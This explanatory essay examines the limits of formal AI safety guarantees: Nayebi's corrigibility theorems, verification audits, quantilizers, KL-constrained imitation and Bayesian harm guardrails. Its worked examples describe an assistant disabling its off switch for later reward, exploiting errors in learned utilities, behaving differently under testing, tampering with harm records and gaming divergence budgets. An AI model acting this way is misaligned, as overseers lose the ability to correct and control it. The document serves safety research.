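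Nayebi's July 2025 proof gives a higher limit of 1/3 when the smallest impact is 1. Nayebi derives this figure by comparing how fast the margin and the possible future loss grow as α₄ increases, but leaves out the other weights, which must increase with α₄. Nayebi's February 2026 version still requires each margin to exceed ε₀, so the limit of 1/10 applies to it too.

A low discount factor also loosens the bound. An assistant that barely values the future loses almost nothing by misbehaving in a late round, so near-optimal performance overall is weak evidence about those rounds, which is why the bound contains powers of 1/γ. With γ = 0.005 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.11 for one round and 21.6 for two. Even at γ = 0.1, the sum of powers for ten rounds is about 1.1 billion, so the errors would have to be smaller than one part in a billion.

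The bound on the failure probability grows linearly with the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. Nayebi's blog post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes the growth as linear and not exponential, which is true only for the errors.

### Why clipping the reward does not help

For discount factors of one-half or more, Nayebi suggests reward clipping, which keeps scores within fixed limits. This is common in reinforcement learning and would reduce the possible loss in later rounds.

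But clipping also shrinks the margins. If designers limit the score in each round to between −K and K, an assistant can lose at most 2K in one round by misbehaving, so no margin can be larger than 2K. The possible future loss is 2Kγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2K whenever γ is at least one-half. Clipping the total score therefore can't satisfy the theorem's condition in the range for which Nayebi recommends it. Clipping only the task utility does not help either, because the four safety utilities alone keep the limit on γ below 1/10.

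A reader of Nayebi's post objected that the scheme works only if the assistant is short-sighted about the safety utilities. Nayebi replied that each of these utilities is a one-step test, so discounting never affects them.

The assistant in the theorem, however, maximises the sum over all rounds, and one violation can bring many rounds of task reward. Suppose γ is 0.97 and an engineer would refuse a restart that would raise the task utility from −1 to 1 in each of the next 99 rounds. If the assistant disables the off switch and acts at once, it loses at most 40 for failing to wait, 12 for the switch and 6 for the impact, or 58 in total. The later gain in task utility is worth 61.5. The assistant can wait and tell the truth in every later round, and the stepwise inaction baseline does not penalise it again for the disabled switch. With the example weights, the assistant therefore does best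 by breaking the rule once.

A separate theorem by Nayebi suggests the same difficulty. No single reward function makes an agent that maximises its discounted sum corrigible in all environments where the agent can shut down, can rewire its own reward, and may earn positive reward in states that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi argues that the five utilities avoid this result because the gaps between their weights make safety outweigh the task. In the example above, safety outweighs the task within each round but not across rounds.

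Designers could instead make the assistant apply the safety utilities separately in each round and plan ahead only among the choices that pass. The single-step bound would then apply to each round, if the errors were equally small each time. With a bound of 0.058 per round, the total probability over ten rounds would be at most 0.58, and by 18 rounds the bound would exceed 1.

For the multi-step theorem, Nayebi defines the action that creates a sub-agent so that the sub-agent automatically receives the same five utilities as the assistant. This definition covers copies the assistant launches through that action, but not the helper that Armstrong's robot builds from spare parts.

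### Human benefit and loss of control

Two further parts of the multi-step theorem say less than they appear to. The first concerns net human benefit, the expected task utility over all rounds minus what an immediate shutdown would have given. Even with no errors, the theorem guarantees only that this is at least

(g − B) · (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

In this version, g is the lowest expected task utility after any history without a failure. Task utility is at most B, so g is too, and the guarantee is negative unless g equals B, in which case the theorem allows no error. This is because the proof allows for a shutdown that earns the maximum utility B in every round. If a shutdown were worth 0, the formula would have g in place of g − B, and a vigilant human would be enough to make it non-negative without errors.

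The other part concerns gradual loss of control. Nayebi represents this with a meter L that starts at 0, when people have full control, and can rise to 1. If no failure occurs, the theorem states that

P(L ever exceeds λ) ≤ exp(−λ² / 2T)

For ten rounds and λ = 1, the right-hand side is exp(−1/20), or about 0.95. It is still 0.61 for one round, and it rises to 0.995 for 100 rounds. The formula is this weak because it allows the meter to move across its whole range in a single round.

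The assumptions also conflict. The proof requires that the meter is never expected to rise, which means that a meter that starts at 0 and can't go below 0 has to stay at 0. But the model adds random noise to the meter each round, which would sometimes raise it or push it below 0. In the 2026 version, Nayebi calls the meter a mathematical device that the assistant is not rewarded for controlling. None of the five utilities includes it, so an assistant could avoid all three kinds of failure while approved actions steadily raised the meter.

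### Can anyone verify the error bounds?

The single-step bound avoids the problems of the multi-step one, but using it still requires establishing the two errors. The abstract of Nayebi's paper refers to utilities learned to a certain mean-squared error, the average of the squared errors. The theorems require a much stronger condition, a limit on the error in every possible history. A total utility with a mean-squared error of 0.0001 might be wrong by 0.01 everywhere, or it might be perfect except for an error of 10 in one history out of a million.

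An optimiser tends to find such exceptions. Suppose the learned truthfulness utility wrongly scores one unusual false sentence as true. If that sentence makes the engineer more likely to approve, the assistant has an incentive to use it every time. The sentence might never have appeared in the training data, so the average error on that data would be tiny even though the assistant lied in every round. This is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in its reward instead of doing what the designers intended.

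Testing can't rule out these errors in every history. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10⁶⁰ forms, even without counting the states and observations. Testing a random sample shows only that large errors are rare in histories like those tested.

In the same blog post, Nayebi summarises a separate paper with the similar conclusion that reward hacking is inevitable when the number of states is large, because people and AI systems would have to exchange too much information to agree on every rare case. So the corrigibility theorems require an accuracy that, according to Nayebi's other work, is out of reach in large environments. Nayebi's answer is to learn the utilities well in the parts of the environment that matter most for safety and to test those parts over several turns of interaction. This is sensible, but the theorem no longer applies if the assistant can leave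 the tested parts.

The theorem assumes more than its proof needs. The proof uses the model error only to compare the assistant's policy with a corrected one, so the average error under those two policies would be enough. Designers could estimate this average by running the assistant and having experts judge how often it lied or caused an impact. But they could then count the failures directly and would not need the margins.

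The control error is also hard to measure, since nobody knows the best possible policy for a large model. The theorem converts known errors into a failure probability, but does not provide a way to measure them. In slides for the January 2026 talk, Nayebi says that whether the failure probabilities are acceptable depends on the deployment.

Earlier off-switch proofs also depended on their assumptions. The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines those based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an assistant learns what a person wants while working with them. A contributor to the post remarked that every proof comes with an assumption.

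### Why no checker works for every agent

The theorems also assume that the assistant keeps its five utilities. An attacker might replace them, and Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs. Now suppose somebody has a checker that always gives the right answer about agents:

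1. Take any program whose halting behaviour is unknown.
2. Build an agent that runs the program and does nothing else until the program stops. If it stops, the agent takes one forbidden action.
3. Ask the checker whether this agent will ever misbehave.

The agent misbehaves exactly when the program stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

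Simulating every possible course of events will eventually reveal a violation if one can occur, but no amount of simulation can confirm that none ever will. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult scalable oversight methods, which help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge.

Despite this result, it is still possible to prove some agents safe. An agent whose program contains only the no-op is safe, and engineers can design other agents so that a proof is possible. According to Nayebi, the available responses are to restrict the kinds of agent, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. In the blog post, Nayebi calls the proof of the result simple and says it may already be part of the field's folklore.

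### Checking a fixed number of steps

The halting argument no longer applies if the checker looks only at the next H steps, since every simulation then ends. Nayebi defines an agent as safe over those steps if its probability of violating corrigibility is exactly zero. Nayebi claims that a randomised test can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

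The test simulates the agent many times, records whether a violation occurred in each run, and averages the results. The agent counts as safe if the average is below one-quarter, so an agent that commits a violation in 10 per cent of runs would pass almost every time. The proof only guarantees that the estimate is within one-half of the true probability, so even an agent that commits a violation in 70 per cent of runs could pass.

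A stricter threshold would help, but sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance that n runs show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.01 probability of failing on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5 per cent after about 300 runs. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers need about three million clean runs, and no finite number of runs can rule out every rate above zero.

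No known test, whether or not it uses sampling, can always decide in polynomial time if an agent's probability of misbehaving is exactly zero. Suppose an agent guesses values for 100 yes-or-no variables at random and misbehaves only if the guess satisfies a certain logical formula. If exactly one combination satisfies the formula, the agent misbehaves with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero means deciding whether any combination satisfies the formula. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, solves it for every formula. The finite-horizon result as stated implies that such an algorithm exists, but its proof does not provide one.

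With enough runs, testers can still tell agents that never fail from agents that fail at least, say, 1 per cent of the time. Nayebi's test also adds random noise to each result to protect private data. At the paper's weakest privacy setting, the noise is larger than the signal in each run, so keeping both kinds of mistake to about 5 per cent would take more than 200,000 runs, compared with 300 without the noise.

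Nayebi describes the audit as a zero-knowledge proof, in which the auditor learns only whether the agent is safe and a company can keep its model's weights secret. But the company sends nothing in the proof and the auditor runs the test alone, so the auditor needs a copy of the agent, or at least the ability to run it, before the test begins.

Nayebi recommends repeating such audits throughout an agent's use. A single audit misses an agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave, but a new audit that starts from the agent's current state can catch it. But the remaining risks add up. If each audit limits the chance of a violation in the next H steps to 1 per cent, the combined limit over 100 periods is 100 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, each audit has to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs even without the privacy noise. The simulations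 also have to resemble real use closely enough that the agent does not behave differently in them.

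## Bounds from staying close to trusted behaviour and from cautious prediction

Nayebi's margin bounds require an impact measure and precise knowledge of the agent's errors. Other researchers have bounded the probability of harm without measuring impact. Some keep the agent close to behaviour that people trust, while others block any action that a plausible model of the world predicts will cause harm.

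### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If it always picks the most profitable plan, it may pick one that crashes the market. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human traders would do. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

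Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops every action outside the best fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. An action on the borderline keeps only part of its probability. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. If action a leads to an event E with probability P(E | a), then

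P_Q(E) = Σ Q(a) · P(E | a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · P(E | a) = P_D(E)/q

Any event, including one nobody has thought of, is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

Suppose human traders cause a crash in one decision in a million, and the utilities of their actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

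| q | Average utility | Highest probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 1 in 100 |

The first reduction in q brings most of the benefit, but each tenfold reduction multiplies the permitted risk by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as designers turn it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

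The trusted distribution must itself be safe. If human traders caused a crash in one decision in 100, the bound on the probability of a crash at q = 0.01 would be 1, which guarantees nothing. Being safe on average isn't enough. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the designer's true reward into the part the agent receives and an implicit part that it doesn't. Suppose half of all ordinary trades have hidden benefits worth 100 and the other half have hidden costs of 100. Human traders lose nothing on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the costly half and lose 100 every time. Carey proves that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit on how large the hidden benefits can be.

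Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward when its designer wanted it to move. Agents trained to maximise the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents by the true measure. But the quantilizers rarely beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations, and only the one-legged robot with q = 0.01 did so by a wide margin. The theoretical guarantee covered only the pinball task, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

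### Repeated decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer chooses separately at each of T steps, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. With q = 0.01, three steps can make a one-in-a-million sequence certain.

Even a mild quantilizer can fail this way. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and eventually runs the record as software. A trader who chose by tossing a coin would almost never write a dangerous program, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could write any program, since each bit has a base probability of one-half.

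If each step carries its own separate risk, the total risk is at most the sum of those risks, so a hundred steps at one in 10,000 each give at most one in 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to Markov decision processes, and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time.

Designers can also avoid the multiplication by choosing among complete plans. For example, they could draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and carry out the best one. The chance that any of the 100 leads to a given event is at most 100 times the base rate, however long the plans are. But the best of 100 human plans for a long task may be only a little better than a typical one.

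A quantilizer might also build an unrestricted maximiser to do its work. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its restrictions to the agents it builds. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating in this way if doing so is very improbable under the trusted distribution. This limits the chance of such delegation in any one decision, but the chance that it happens at least once grows with the number of decisions.

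### Staying close to a learned imitator

Designers rarely have the trusted distribution, so they train a model to imitate trusted people and keep the agent close to that model. Developers of language models often do this during reinforcement learning by limiting the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. Raising an action's probability from p to 1 requires a divergence of ln(1/p) units, called nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to raise the probability of an event from 1 in 22,026 to 1.

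Such a budget is much looser than a quantilizer's limit. With 10 nats, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76 per cent, whereas a quantilizer that can multiply probabilities by up to 22,026 can raise it only to 2.2 per cent.

A further problem is that an agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the person it imitates, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out, so gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The agent can then take the action every time and diverge from the imitator by 6.9 nats, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

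They prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the trusted person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each additional bit of length halves the weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person and add a clause: after event E, switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
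2. If E has never happened, the data fit both versions equally well.
3. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the altered hypotheses keep at least 2^−Δ as much weight as the originals.
4. When E happens, the agent can follow the near-optimal policy from then on at a total cost of about Δ bits.

Δ is small if both E and the reward function have short descriptions, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

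To see whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent found that if the teacher said nothing, the student usually said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent used most of the budget at the start to establish the silence, and maintaining it used little more. With 10 nats it partly succeeded. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Another language model rated the original model's transcripts above those of the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of comparisons.

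The experiment shows that a per-token limit on divergence is misleading, since silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. It doesn't test the whole argument, because it was small and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being the best policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses put an action at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator puts it at 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remainder. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted person. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

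### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same caution to the agent's model of the world. Their agent weights many world models by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects the models with the most weight until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward a policy has in any of the selected models. It may instead let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action, and always does so if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

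The theorem concerns any event E that has not happened before. Imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. If w is the agent's prior weight on this twin, then

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/w

The proof uses the fact that no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true world's weight has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its prior value, so the same is true of the twin's weight. While the twin's weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent includes the twin among its models. Any policy that would cause E at the current step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

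If the true world has a prior weight of 0.001 and the twin has a hundredth of that, w is 0.00001. Keeping the probability below 1 per cent then requires β = 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because the agent could start with much more weight on the true world.

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true world and that the agent always observes rewards above some positive minimum. The models must also include the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by considering only events that a computer can detect within similar limits.

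The designers don't have to describe E, but the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones. The first use of a new cure is as unprecedented as the first release of a new virus. And if the mentor has already broken one vase, the theorem no longer applies to breaking others.

The mentor can also take the last step towards an event that the agent began to bring about. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to favour heads. However pessimistic the agent is, an observer is certain to become 99 per cent sure eventually that the choices are biased. The theorem implies only that the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to that point.

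Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They give no limit on how long either takes, and the agent requires too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models.

### A bound on harm for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics to check actions that another system proposes. The paper compares the method to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. Nobody knows which one, so the committee accepts an action only if every member considers the risk low enough.

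A theory belongs to the committee if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory on the committee

This follows because the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory stays on the committee, so the maximum is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

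Suppose three theories assess the same action:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.036. With α = 0.1 the committee leaves out C, and the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.01 it includes C, and the bound is 0.60. A guardrail that rejects anything above 0.05 would allow the action in the first two cases and block it in the third.

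If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm is eventually enough. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible actions, in which the machine explodes if the reward is too large. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, and sometimes did worse on both safety and reward. The game has 1,024 possible settings with equal prior weight, so the theory gives a 95 per cent guarantee only if α is below about 0.00005.

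Even perfect knowledge of the risks doesn't help if the threshold is too high. If each of the 25 actions in a game has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent.

Someone also has to record when harm occurs. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the records fail. If α is small enough, the guardrail considers both theories and can block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

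Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power should make such estimates more accurate, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse. But a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and the agent might learn to find the network's errors.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors with nearly the same training loss. If at most a fraction R of any group is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous members of a group at most C times as common, then the final probability is at most C × R. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the bound is one in 10,000. The calculation is the same as for a quantilizer. The theorem assumes the limit on C, so developers would have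 to justify it for their own training process.

### What each bound takes for granted

The table shows what each method would need for a bound of one in 10,000:

| Method | Assumption | Setting | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Trusted people cause the event once in a million decisions | q = 0.01 | One decision |
| Pessimistic agent | Prior weight of 0.00001 on the twin world, and a mentor who won't cause the event | β = 0.999999999 | The agent's whole lifetime |
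| Harm bound | Prior weight of 0.001 on the true theory | α just below 0.0000001 | The chance that the estimate of harm is ever too low |

Designers can partly check the quantilizer's assumption against records of what people have done, but they can't check a prior weight this way, because no amount of data shows that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, the theory that best predicts everyday observations may still be wrong about a rare disaster. The online calibration described earlier avoids both assumptions, but it has to observe losses before it becomes more cautious.

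### What counts as a catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures how much of what people value an agent destroys. The baseline value V_∅ is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V_⊥ is the expected value of a very simple course of events that is unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, for example, this could be a world of random blocks where a city used to be. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

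V ≤ V_∅ − η · (V_∅ − V_⊥)

In the paper's grid world, V_∅ is about 7.8 and V_⊥ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 or less has lost at least half the value. A small η reflects that breaking a vase is harmful but hardly catastrophic.

This definition applies to an average over possible outcomes, so it can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of reducing the value to 0 and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 8.8. The average is 8.7, which is above the baseline, so the definition does not count the result as catastrophic to any degree. The other bounds concern events, so designers would have to apply the threshold to each outcome rather than to the average.

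Designers would then need to know the value of every outcome. The pessimistic agent doesn't need them to supply this information, but a complicated definition of the catastrophe still weakens its bound. If the agent's prior halves a model's weight for each additional bit, and describing the catastrophe takes 1,000 bits, the twin world has about 2^−1000 times the weight of the true one. Designers would get a stronger bound by choosing a simple event that includes the catastrophe, but the agent would then avoid many harmless things too.

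### Estimating very small probabilities

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by sampling takes about three million runs without a failure, as calculated earlier. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate such rates without finding any failures. For example, suppose a detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong, and each is strong in one case in 100. If the features are independent, the detector flags an action with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

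One version of the method summarises the signals in each layer of the network by their averages and correlations, and uses these to estimate the same statistics for the next layer, until it reaches the detector's output. In the experiments so far, such methods have not beaten importance sampling, which draws risky inputs more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

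The estimate can be far too low if the features are correlated. In the example, the true probability is one in 100 if a single cause makes all 20 features strong together. The method also needs a catastrophe detector, which nobody yet knows how to build.

The Alignment Research Center argues that rough estimates could still be useful. A model that hides harmful aims during testing should occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, so its estimated failure rate should be far higher than that of a harmless model. A rough estimate might reveal this difference, but it wouldn't establish the one-in-a-million base rate that the quantilizer needs.
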